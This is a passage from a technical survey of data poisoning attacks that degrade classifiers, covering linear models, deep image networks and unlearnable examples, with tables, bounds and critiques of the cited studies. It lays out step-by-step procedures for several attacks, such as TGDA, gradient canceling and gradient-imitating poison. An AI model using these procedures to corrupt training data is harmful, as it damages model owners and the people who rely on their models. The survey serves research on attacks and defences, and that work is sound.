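Shifting the boundary adds less than half a percentage point of error in every row. A flip ruins the classifier, but the poison has to lie almost 40 times as far from zero as the class means. The separation between the class means affects this distance more than the spread within each class does. With σ at 1, moving the means to −2.5 and 2.5 lowers the required u from 199 to about 115.

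Ordinary learners can also shrink their weights, which gives the attacker an option between these two extremes. When Suya and colleagues let w take any value on artificial data, the error rose gradually as u increased. Distant poison pushed w towards zero, which brought the clean scores closer together and made a small shift in the boundary more harmful. For a given separation between the classes, poisoning did more damage when the classes were more spread out.

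### A limit for any linear classifier

For real datasets with many features, Suya and colleagues derived an upper bound. With the hinge loss, it is

error after poisoning ≤ (clean loss of the clean model) + ε · (1 + width)

This applies a bound that Steinhardt and colleagues derived for the min-max attack. No permitted poison can push the minimized training loss above any model's clean loss plus ε times that model's highest loss at a permitted point. For the clean model, that highest loss is at most 1 + width if the boundary passes through the permitted set. The bound on loss also bounds the error, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

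For a clean loss of 0.05, a width of 8 and an ε of 3%, the bound is 32%. For a width of 200, it is above 100%, so it is uninformative. Suya and colleagues lowered the bound by searching for a better comparison model than the clean one. This gave approximate bounds of 20.1% for the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish photos. The best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%, so the bounds don't rule out much stronger attacks, even on the datasets that look robust.

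### How well the ratios explain the damage

The table shows results for linear SVMs at ε = 3%. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Error increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
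| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The three datasets with the highest ratios lost the least accuracy, and the two versions of Enron, which had the lowest ratios, lost the most. Enron's permitted set is about 100 times as wide as the distance between its class means. Neither ratio alone gives the full order of accuracy losses. Dogfish has a higher ratio of separation to spread than MNIST 4–9 but lost slightly more accuracy, perhaps because its permitted set is wider.

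On Dogfish, the attacker had the test photos, and the poison overfitted to them. Error reached 31.8% on the test set but only 6.5% on the clean training set. Suya and colleagues therefore took both sets into account in reporting the error increase. On the test set alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

Models with higher clean error are not always easier to poison. Filtered Enron has almost no clean error but lost 33 points, while Adult has a clean error of 21.5% and lost only 3.

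Adult's high ratios depend partly on how Suya and colleagues calculated them. They used only the test points that the clean model classified correctly, because poisoning can add errors only among those points. But this also discards points where the classes overlap, which raises the ratio of separation to spread. When they included every test point, Adult's ratio of separation to spread fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Its ratio of separation to width fell only to 0.18, still between the values for the robust digit pairs and MNIST 4–9. Adult is therefore better evidence that width matters than that spread does.

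Widening the set of permitted poisoned points for one dataset gives stronger evidence than comparing seven datasets, because the clean data and the clean model stay the same. Suya and colleagues did this by letting poisoned images of 1s and 7s have pixel values above the normal maximum of 1.

| Highest permitted pixel value | Error increase (points) | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
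| 3 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.02 |

Such images could not exist, but the test isolates the effect of width. To test spread, Suya and colleagues replaced 30% of the digits, chosen from those farthest from the boundary, with copies of those nearest to it. The increase in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points as the ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55. But the ratio of separation to width also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so either change could be responsible.

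### Filtering the data and improving the features

If these ratios matter, a defender can try to raise them, for example by discarding training points that lie too far from the centre of their class, which narrows the permitted set. Suya and colleagues tested such a filter on three datasets. On MNIST 1–7 with ε at 10%, it cut the error increase from 7.7 points to 1.0. On Dogfish with ε at 3%, it roughly halved the increase.

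On Enron, also at 3%, the filter raised the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error increase fell only from 31.9 to 25.6 points. MNIST 4–9 has a similar ratio, 0.14, yet its error rose by 6.6 points without a filter. The filter may have helped Enron so little because it left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18.

Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Deeper networks and longer training gave higher ratios and smaller error increases, with a correlation of −0.98 between the error increase and each ratio. These networks had been trained on images that included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues excluded both classes from that training, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for separation to spread and −0.90 for separation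 to width. They assumed that the network supplying the features was not poisoned and that the defender rejects any feature value outside the clean range.

These results are mostly correlations across a handful of datasets and models. The error increases come from known attacks rather than optimal ones, so a stronger attack could change the ranking. The ratios also depend on the learner, and in a preliminary test they did not explain differences between neural network architectures.

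### Weaker regularization, more damage

A defender can easily change a learner's regularization, the penalty on large weights. Earlier studies disagreed about whether regularization protects linear models.

In a model with one weight, it does not. Suppose the least-squares learner for the ten-point dataset also pays a penalty of ½μw². After the attacker adds a point at x with the label −1, the weight is

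w = (20 − x) / (80 + x² + μ)

A stronger penalty shrinks the weight but never changes its sign, so every prediction still reverses once x passes 20.

A penalty can help when there are more features, because the attacker can use ones that the clean data barely constrain. Suppose one feature has mean zero and variance v, and is uncorrelated with the label and the other features. The attacker adds points with the label +1 that have the value x for this feature and zero for every other. If the learner minimizes half the average squared error plus the same penalty, the feature's weight becomes

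εx / (v + εx² + μ)

The attacker can give the useless feature a weight of at most ½√(ε/(v + μ)), by setting x to √((v + μ)/ε). With v at 0.01 and ε at 3%, that weight is 0.87 without a penalty and 0.09 if μ is 1. The same penalty only halves the weight of a useful feature with a variance of 1. It also raises the attacker's best x from 0.58 to 5.8, which may be outside the permitted set.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) tested weak and strong regularization in linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. The training set had 500 images of 8s and 9s, plus up to 125 poisoned ones (ε = 25%). Poisoning did more damage to the weakly regularized version of each learner. The pattern was the same with a training set of 300 face photos, although the difference was not statistically significant for logistic regression.

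Demontis and colleagues describe weakly regularized models as more complex, meaning they can fit the training data more closely. They warn against using this measure of complexity to compare different types of learner, such as SVMs and neural networks. As in the original SVM attack, the training sets were small, which probably made regularization look especially valuable.

### Attacking through a substitute model

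Poison designed against a substitute model does not always transfer to the real one. Demontis and colleagues analysed when it does. For a small change in a poisoned point, the increase in the real model's validation loss is approximately

(size of the change) × (size of the real model's hypergradient) × cos(angle)

The angle is between the hypergradients of the substitute and the real model. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using the substitute. If they are at right angles, the change has almost no effect. The second factor depends only on the real model and tends to be smaller when regularization is strong.

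In the digit experiments, the best substitute usually had about the same level of regularization as the victim model, so an attacker would benefit from knowing that level. The main exceptions were strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which transferred better to linear models in general. In the face experiments, weakly and strongly regularized substitutes did not differ significantly.

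In some cases, poison designed on a substitute model did more harm than poison designed on the real one. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother substitute can lead the search to a better local maximum. So even an attack with full knowledge of the learner may fall well short of the worst case.

Random forests and neural networks mostly withstood poison designed on strongly regularized linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest, much as Müller and colleagues do, that this is because a flexible learner can fit unusual poison without changing its other predictions. But they did not design any poison directly against either kind of model, so the result shows only that this poison transferred badly.

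### Choosing the penalty after the attack

Most of these experiments fix the penalty's strength before the attack. In practice, a developer often chooses it by comparing several values on validation data, and the best value may change once the training set contains poison. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) argued in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* that fixing the penalty makes learners look more fragile than they are. They let the defender choose the strength that minimizes the validation loss while the attacker chooses poison to maximize that loss.

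*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* extends this work to more datasets and models. Its logistic-regression experiments cover three image tasks, each with 5,000 training images, and the poison replaces up to 35% of them. The defender also has 500 or 1,000 trusted images for choosing the penalty. The experiments compare four ways of setting it:

| Penalty | Without an attack | Under attack |
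|---|---|---|
| None | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Chosen on clean data, then fixed | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Very strong, fixed | Higher error | Error rises moderately |
| Chosen on trusted data after poisoning | Low error | Error rises moderately |

The defender chose a stronger penalty as the amount of poison increased, until the strength levelled off. Squared and absolute penalties gave similar protection. The results support Demontis and colleagues' finding with ten times as many training images, but they also show that a very strong penalty has a downside when nobody attacks.

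They also qualify the results of Xiao and colleagues' attack on feature selection, which fixed the regularization penalty regardless of the amount of poison. A defender with trusted data could have responded with a stronger penalty. Poisoning still changed which features logistic regression ranked highest, though regularization made the ranking more stable.

Much of the protection comes from the trusted data. Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly splits the training set into parts for training and testing, so it would leave poison in both parts and could favour the wrong penalty. But on two of the three tasks, the regularized model had a lower error under attack when the trusted set was smaller. The attacker in these experiments could see the trusted images too, and a larger set made it easier to design poison that also worked on new inputs.

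## What attacks on deep networks have achieved

With 3% poison, the best attacks on a linear SVM added about 20 percentage points of error on the Enron emails. Most attacks available in 2022 had almost no effect at that rate on deep networks trained on full image datasets. Newer attacks have done more, but the largest results come with caveats, such as pixel values that no real image can have, an attacker who sees the network's weights throughout training, or a single short run per test.

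### Label flips

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) compared several attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, with ε at 3%. Some earlier studies had used only two classes or about a thousand images. The attacker knew the training data, the network and the training procedure, but not the test data.

The simplest attack added images with wrong labels, replacing each label y with 10 − y, so that a 3 became a 7. It lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (one that scans images with small filters) by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST, and that of ResNet-18 by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10. Neither drop is distinguishable from zero, because both test sets contain 10,000 images and chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.1 points for the first network and 0.2 for the second. The same attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by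 1.52 points.

Lu, Kamath and Yu also tried adding as many flipped points as clean ones. The convolutional network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy, and a plain three-layer network lost 0.1. These surprisingly small losses probably depend on which wrong labels the attack used. Under the 10 − y rule, most digits would appear about equally often with the right label and with one particular wrong label, so no learner could identify the correct one. Wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine classes would be far less misleading.

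*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise during training halved the accuracy lost to random label flips. The same defence did little against a stronger indiscriminate attack.

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed label flips specifically for deep networks. The attacker trains a network on the clean data and keeps a score for every combination of image and class. The score starts at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. After each pass through the data, the attacker lowers each score according to how low a probability the network assigns to that class, then rescales the scores. Finally, the attacker relabels the images with the lowest scores, giving each one its lowest-scoring class.

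The flips tend to fall on images far from any class boundary, much like those in the early attacks on SVMs, and they form clusters. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were flipped this way, a network learned the wrong labels first, and after a few passes through the data the wrong labels had a lower loss than the correct ones. Many noise-tolerant training methods assume that networks learn correct labels first, so they treat examples with a high loss as mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues report that their flips significantly reduced the performance of 11 noise-tolerant methods.

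Neither this result nor the 2022 benchmark shows whether a few well-chosen flips can harm a deep network. This result comes from an attacker who can relabel 40% of a dataset and so has far more power than one who adds 3%. The near-zero drops in the benchmark came from flips that nobody had optimized.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Existing bilevel attacks did little better than label flips on the full datasets. The back-gradient attack, which differentiates through a limited number of training steps, ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against the MNIST convolutional network and reduced its accuracy by 0.09 points. It creates poisoned points one at a time, so it takes longer on a larger dataset even if ε stays the same.

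Lu, Kamath and Yu proposed a faster method called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The network takes ordinary gradient steps on the mixed data, then the attacker changes the poison in a step that should raise the validation loss. The two alternate, so the attacker does not wait for the network to finish training before each change.

For the attacker's step, TGDA calculates the hypergradient, −vᵀB, at the network's current parameters. B measures how changes to the poison affect the training gradient. Like the influence attack on linear models, TGDA finds v with conjugate gradients, which needs only Hessian-vector products. The hypergradient is approximate because the network has not finished training.

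TGDA also avoids optimizing each image separately. A second neural network, the generator, takes a clean training image and its label and outputs a poisoned version of the image. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights φ, which takes one more application of the chain rule:

dV/dφ = −vᵀB · (dP/dφ)

Here V is the validation loss and P is the whole set of poisoned images. Each update to φ changes all of the images at once, so the running time does not grow with ε. The full attack has four steps:

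1. Train the target network on clean data, and train the generator to reproduce the images it receives.
2. Pass a fixed set of training images through the generator to produce the poison, keeping their original labels.
3. Alternate between one step for the generator and 20 steps for the target network, for 200 passes through the data.
4. Add the final poison to the clean data and train a new network from scratch.

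The first step keeps the poisoned images close to real ones, and when the attack targets a neural network, they look almost unchanged. The attack is therefore clean-label, meaning the labels look right to a human inspector. Preparing the generator this way also made the poison more harmful. Without this step, the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 0.41 points.

The table shows the accuracy drops on MNIST at ε = 3%, in percentage points. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

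| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Hours for the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Min-max with targets | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

TGDA lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points, which is well below ε. However, the network's clean error was only 0.87%, so the attack more than doubled its errors.

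TGDA did more damage on CIFAR-10, where it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. This 5.54-point drop exceeds ε and doubles the network's error. The attack took 162 hours, with the data split across eight graphics processors. An adapted version of MetaPoison, an attack designed to cause errors on chosen inputs, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points. TGDA's results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points across three runs on ResNet-18.

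The attacker does not always need to know the exact network. Poison designed against the MNIST convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison designed for the three-layer network. Poison designed for the three-layer network lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.62 points. The convolutional network's poison also lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 points for poison designed against logistic regression, so TGDA had not found the worst case even for a convex learner.

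### Gradient canceling

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports much larger drops in accuracy from an attack that starts with a harmful network. The attack, gradient canceling, extends the KKT attack to deep networks. The KKT attack designs poison for target parameters chosen in advance.

To find a target, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data and changes its weights directly to reduce its accuracy, within a limit on the size of the change. A change as large as the weights themselves cost the MNIST convolutional network 86 points. But more harmful targets also tend to require more poison, so Lu, Kamath and Yu used milder targets for the neural networks, which cost them 20 to 25 points. The attack then proceeds as follows:

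1. Calculate g, the average gradient of the clean data at the target parameters.
2. Copy a random sample of the training images to use as the initial poison, and keep their labels fixed.
3. Calculate p, the average gradient of the poison at the target parameters.
4. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images to reduce ½‖g + εp‖², then return to step 3.

The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't need to train a network while optimizing the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu repeated steps 3 and 4 for 1,000 passes and then trained a new network from scratch on the mixed data. The attacker knew the network's architecture and the clean training data.

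The next table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points. The last column shows the drop that the target parameters themselves would cause. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photos in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient canceling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 |
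| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 20.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

At ε = 3%, every drop in accuracy was at least twice ε, and on the two photo datasets it was more than four times ε. Raising ε from 3% to 100% lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only another 4.6 points.

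None of these targets is reachable at ε = 3%, because the proven minimum amount of poison ranges from about 10% for the TinyImageNet target to 63% for the three-layer network. Retraining must therefore have led to other parameters, but these still caused between about 30% and 63% of the target's damage in the four neural networks. As with the KKT attack, an attacker can benefit from aiming at a model that the poison cannot fully produce.

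Lu, Kamath and Yu also strengthened the attack by halving all the target's weights, which reduces the amount of poison the target requires. The drop for the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 3% grew from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

### Poison that could be a real image

In the main results for gradient canceling, the attack let pixel values go outside the range of the clean images, so a simple range check could detect the poison or make it less harmful. Lu, Kamath and Yu also tested a version that clips the poison to the clean range, and they ran it against a defence called Sever. Sever removes the training points whose gradients stand out most, and in this test it removed as many points as the attacker had added. The table shows the drops in accuracy on MNIST at ε = 3%.

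| Model | No limit on pixels | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.97 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Clipping reduced the damage by between 39% and 51%. The clipped attack still lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points, about five times as much as TGDA and nearly twice ε, so the attack on this network does not depend entirely on impossible images. The drop remained above ε even with Sever.

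The results on larger networks are harder to judge because clipping was tested only on MNIST. If clipping had the same proportional effect on ResNet-18 as on the MNIST convolutional network, the CIFAR-10 accuracy drop would shrink from 13.73 points to about 8.4. This is only an illustration, since pixel values are distributed differently in colour photos and handwritten digits. The drops of 13.73 and 13.22 points for the two ResNets are therefore better read as results for an attacker who can use pixel values outside the valid range than as estimates of the damage valid images would cause.

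Lu, Kamath and Yu also tested a defence that splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by voting. With ε at 0.8%, the unclipped attack lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. Splitting the data into 1,200 parts reduced this drop to 1.66 points. But the defence itself lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

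### New poison at every training step

An attacker who poisons a dataset once must finish before training begins. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) studies an attacker with much more access. Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples and update their weights after each batch. This attacker sees the current weights at every step and adds newly made images to the next batch. The attacker also knows the training algorithm and has separate data from the same distribution, but cannot see the clean examples in the batch.

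The method adapts attacks on distributed training, in which many computers calculate gradients and send them to a server. A malicious computer can send any gradient it likes, while an attacker who supplies images has to accept whatever gradients those images produce. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier therefore search for images that imitate a malicious gradient:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of the clean gradients from the attacker's own data.
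2. Calculate a malicious gradient. The most successful type, known as "Little is Enough", takes the mean for each parameter and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until their gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, keeping every pixel within the valid range.

An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values and the small convolutional network in the main experiments has 1.6 million parameters.

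When poison made up 1% of each batch and the network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, three of the four runs diverged, meaning that training failed to settle on a solution. The paper describes the resulting accuracy as random, about 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At 5% poison, the attack also caused severe damage when the learner defended itself by averaging only the gradients close to most of the others.

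In other settings, the attack was much less effective:

- **A different training algorithm.** Adam, a widely used method that rescales each update, prevented the collapse. With 1% poison, the network's best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison it fell to 62.1%, and the network took 22 passes to reach its best result instead of 4.
- **Other malicious gradients.** At 1%, two simpler types, which try to reverse or stall each training step, only slightly slowed training.
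- **A different architecture.** A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, collapsed only at higher poison rates and under the two simpler types of gradient.
- **More realistic images.** The attack did less damage when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one.

Sending the malicious gradients directly was more powerful. At a 1% share, all three types reduced the convolutional network to chance accuracy under both plain gradient descent and Adam. Limiting the attacker to images weakened the attack considerably but did not rule out a complete failure.

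The 1% figure is not comparable with ε in the earlier experiments. A dataset attacker supplies a fixed set of images that the network trains on in every pass. Here, the attacker replaces the images at every step, so a full run of 50 passes would use about half as many different poisoned images as clean ones. The attacker also makes each image using the network's exact weights at that step, which a dataset attacker cannot know in advance.

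People who contribute data to a model don't usually see its weights after every update. In distributed training, participants do receive the weights, but they often send back gradients, so a malicious participant could use the stronger direct attack. An operator would also notice a run that diverged and could return to an earlier version of the network. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier found that stopping training early limited the damage.

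### Shutting down neurons

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested poison that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to the dataset once. Their attacks target a known weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero and no gradient passes through it, so it stops learning.

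The attacker first damages a private copy of the network, either by ordering 75 training examples so that each update makes the sum of the weights in one layer as low as possible, or by rearranging the weights of two neighbouring layers to concentrate their negative contributions. The attacker then calculates a gradient for one digit on the damaged copy and creates synthetic images whose gradients point in the same direction.

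Li and colleagues added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 MNIST training images, so ε was about 0.33%. They then trained a fully connected ReLU network for five passes, with new initial weights and the data in random order. The network reached about 96% accuracy on clean data. With poison from the first method, accuracy was 86–88% for nine of the ten digits. With the second, it was around 87% for eight of them.

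These drops of 8 to 10 points are roughly 25 to 30 times ε, a much higher ratio than gradient canceling achieved on any neural network at ε = 3%. If they hold up, this is a remarkably efficient attack. But the evidence is weak, because each condition had only one run, all with the same random seed. Some of the results are also inconsistent:

- Poison labelled 9 had almost no effect with the first method. With the second, accuracy dropped at first but recovered by the fourth pass.
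- Poison labelled 6 from the second method kept accuracy at 86–87% for four passes, after which it rose to 94–95%.
- When Li and colleagues added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, the network recovered to nearly its clean accuracy with both methods.

The last result is especially puzzling because ten times as much poison did less lasting harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that five passes are too few to show whether the other networks would also recover. In the 2022 benchmark, a three-layer network trained for 100 passes reached 98% on the same dataset, so the networks here were probably not fully trained.

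The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the drop came from errors across all the digits or mainly from the failure of one class. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set, so a network that failed completely on one digit and classified the others as usual would score about 86%. Accuracy figures for each digit, from several random seeds and longer training runs, would help show which happened.

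## Altering every training example

The attacks in the previous section leave most of the training data clean, and deep networks usually keep most of their accuracy. But barely visible changes to every CIFAR-10 training image have cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 6%, even though every label was still correct.

The owner of the data usually makes the changes, to stop others from training on it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, suggested that people perturb their photos before posting them, so that a network trained on scraped copies learns nothing useful. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, focused on companies, such as a social media site that wants to display its users' photos without letting competitors train on them.

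### Three ways to compute the changes

In most experiments, each colour value in an image may change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

**Error-minimizing noise.** A network learns by correcting its errors, so Huang and colleagues tried to make images that produce almost no error. They look for a small change δ to each image x that solves

minimize over θ: average of [minimum over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

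Both levels minimize the same loss, whereas in the usual bilevel problem the attacker maximizes a different one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 briefly on the perturbed images.
2. Adjust the noise on each image to lower the network's loss, keeping every change within the limit.
3. Repeat until the network gets almost all the perturbed images right.

The noise can be different for every image or identical for all images of a class.

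**Adversarial examples.** An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used such images as training data. They trained a network on clean images, used 250 gradient steps to change each image so that the network misclassified it, and kept the original label. In a class-targeted version, they changed all images of one class so that the network would assign them to the same wrong class.

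**Neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA).** Yuan and Wu's method tackles the usual bilevel problem directly. It uses a theoretical result about very wide networks, whose predictions during training follow a formula. For squared error, the average predictions on validation data after training time t are

K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · (I − e^(−t·K_DD)) · Y

Here Y holds the training labels, K_DD the similarities between training images, and K_VD the similarities between validation and training images. Two images are similar if training on them changes the network's parameters in similar ways. The owner can therefore calculate how the perturbations affect validation loss without training a network at each step. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, consider the attack the first of its kind that does not require knowledge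 of the victim's network.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, with a limit of 8/255 in every row.

| Perturbation | Dataset | Trained on clean images | Trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, per image | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| Error-minimizing, per class | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 16.4% |
| Error-minimizing, per class | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.5% | 2.7% |
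| Adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial examples, class-targeted | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 66.6% | 1.5% |
| NTGA | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 40.8% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The NTGA figures come from *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023). The other perturbations also worked on networks they were not designed for. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples, for instance, left five architectures with 6% to 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Halving the limit to 4/255 weakened them, and the ResNet-18 then reached 40%.

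Results for adversarial examples vary between studies. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial examples did not stop a network from learning when each image had its own noise, but they used 20 gradient steps instead of 250. Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured 76.6% accuracy with a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. The results may depend heavily on both the strength of the optimization and the victim's starting point.

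### The shortcut explanation

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed the leading explanation in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. The perturbations form a simple pattern that reveals the label, and the network learns this pattern instead of the image's content. Clean test images do not contain the pattern, so the network has learned little that helps it classify them.

A pattern can be faint to the eye and still be a strong signal, because it is spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each value moves by 8/255 in a known direction, the changes add up to about 96. If the values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary differences between images would move that total by only about 14. Real pixels vary together, so the actual advantage depends on the pattern.

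Suppose each point in the ten-point dataset gets a shortcut, a second feature equal to 0.01 times its label. Without this feature, least squares gave x a weight of 0.25 and every prediction was right. With it, least squares fits all ten labels exactly by giving the new feature a weight of 100 and x a weight of zero. The new feature is zero on clean inputs, so the model outputs zero for them whatever the value of x.

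Yu and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It matched between 91.5% and 100% of the labels for NTGA, error-minimizing noise, adversarial examples and a fourth attack, compared with 49.9% for a linear classifier fitted to clean images. They then generated random patterns that a linear classifier could easily separate, which took less than three seconds, and added them to CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the result had a test accuracy of 13.5%. The patterns used no information about the images, so a shortcut alone can cause most of the loss in accuracy.

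However, a linearly separable pattern is not always enough, or always necessary. Yu and colleagues had to build their patterns from blocks of identical pixels, because without the blocks, training with ordinary random crops and flips kept accuracy high. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used autoregressive noise, which is harder to separate linearly. A linear classifier matched only 39.6% of its labels, fewer than for clean images, yet the noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise, so they suggest that the pattern needs to be simple, but not necessarily linear.

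Adversarial examples also seem to contain more than an arbitrary code: Fowl and colleagues argue that they carry real features of the wrong class. If the changes push dog photos towards "cat" and the label remains "dog", the network learns to call cat features "dog" and then misclassifies clean photos of cats. This would explain why accuracy fell below chance. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each perturbed image with the wrong class that the original network had assigned to it, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.3% to 75.7%, which an arbitrary code could not explain. The two accounts are compatible, since a pattern can be easy to separate and also resemble another class. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers another explanation, based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

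Networks may also learn some image content despite the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on perturbed data and retrained only the final layer on 5,000 clean images. The network trained on adversarial examples reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. The gain over random weights exceeded 10 percentage points for six of the 11 perturbed datasets they tried, but there was no gain for class-wise error-minimizing noise.

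This is a privacy concern, because the trained network contains information that the owner wanted to withhold. It is less useful to a scraper. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network trained only on 10% of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 clean images, reached 82.3% accuracy.

### When some images stay clean

The effect nearly disappears if part of the training set is clean. The table compares a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on a mixture of clean and altered images with its accuracy after training on the clean images alone. The error-minimizing results are for noise that differs between images.

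| Share perturbed | Error-minimizing, mixture | Clean part alone | Adversarial examples, mixture | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% | – | – |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| 90% | – | – | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – | 6.3% | – |

With 80% of the images perturbed, accuracy was still about 87%. Almost all of the loss came from having fewer clean images, and the perturbed ones usually helped slightly. The perturbed images did the most harm on ImageNet, where a model trained on a half-perturbed mixture scored 61.2% and one trained on the clean half alone scored 62.8%.

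The ten-point example behaves in the same way. If a share λ of the data carries the extra feature and the rest does not, the least-squares weight on x is

w = (1 − λ)/(4 − 2λ)

At λ = 90% the weight is still 0.045, which is enough to classify every clean input correctly. The shortcut cannot reduce the loss on clean points, so the learner has to use x for those. The weight reaches zero only at λ = 100%.

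An attacker who adds a few bad points to a clean dataset has to outweigh the clean data that remains, whereas an owner who perturbs every image leaves no clean data to outweigh. The near-chance results show that a network can fail to use the content of an image when something easier to learn predicts the label, but they do not show that a small share of poison can ruin a large clean dataset.

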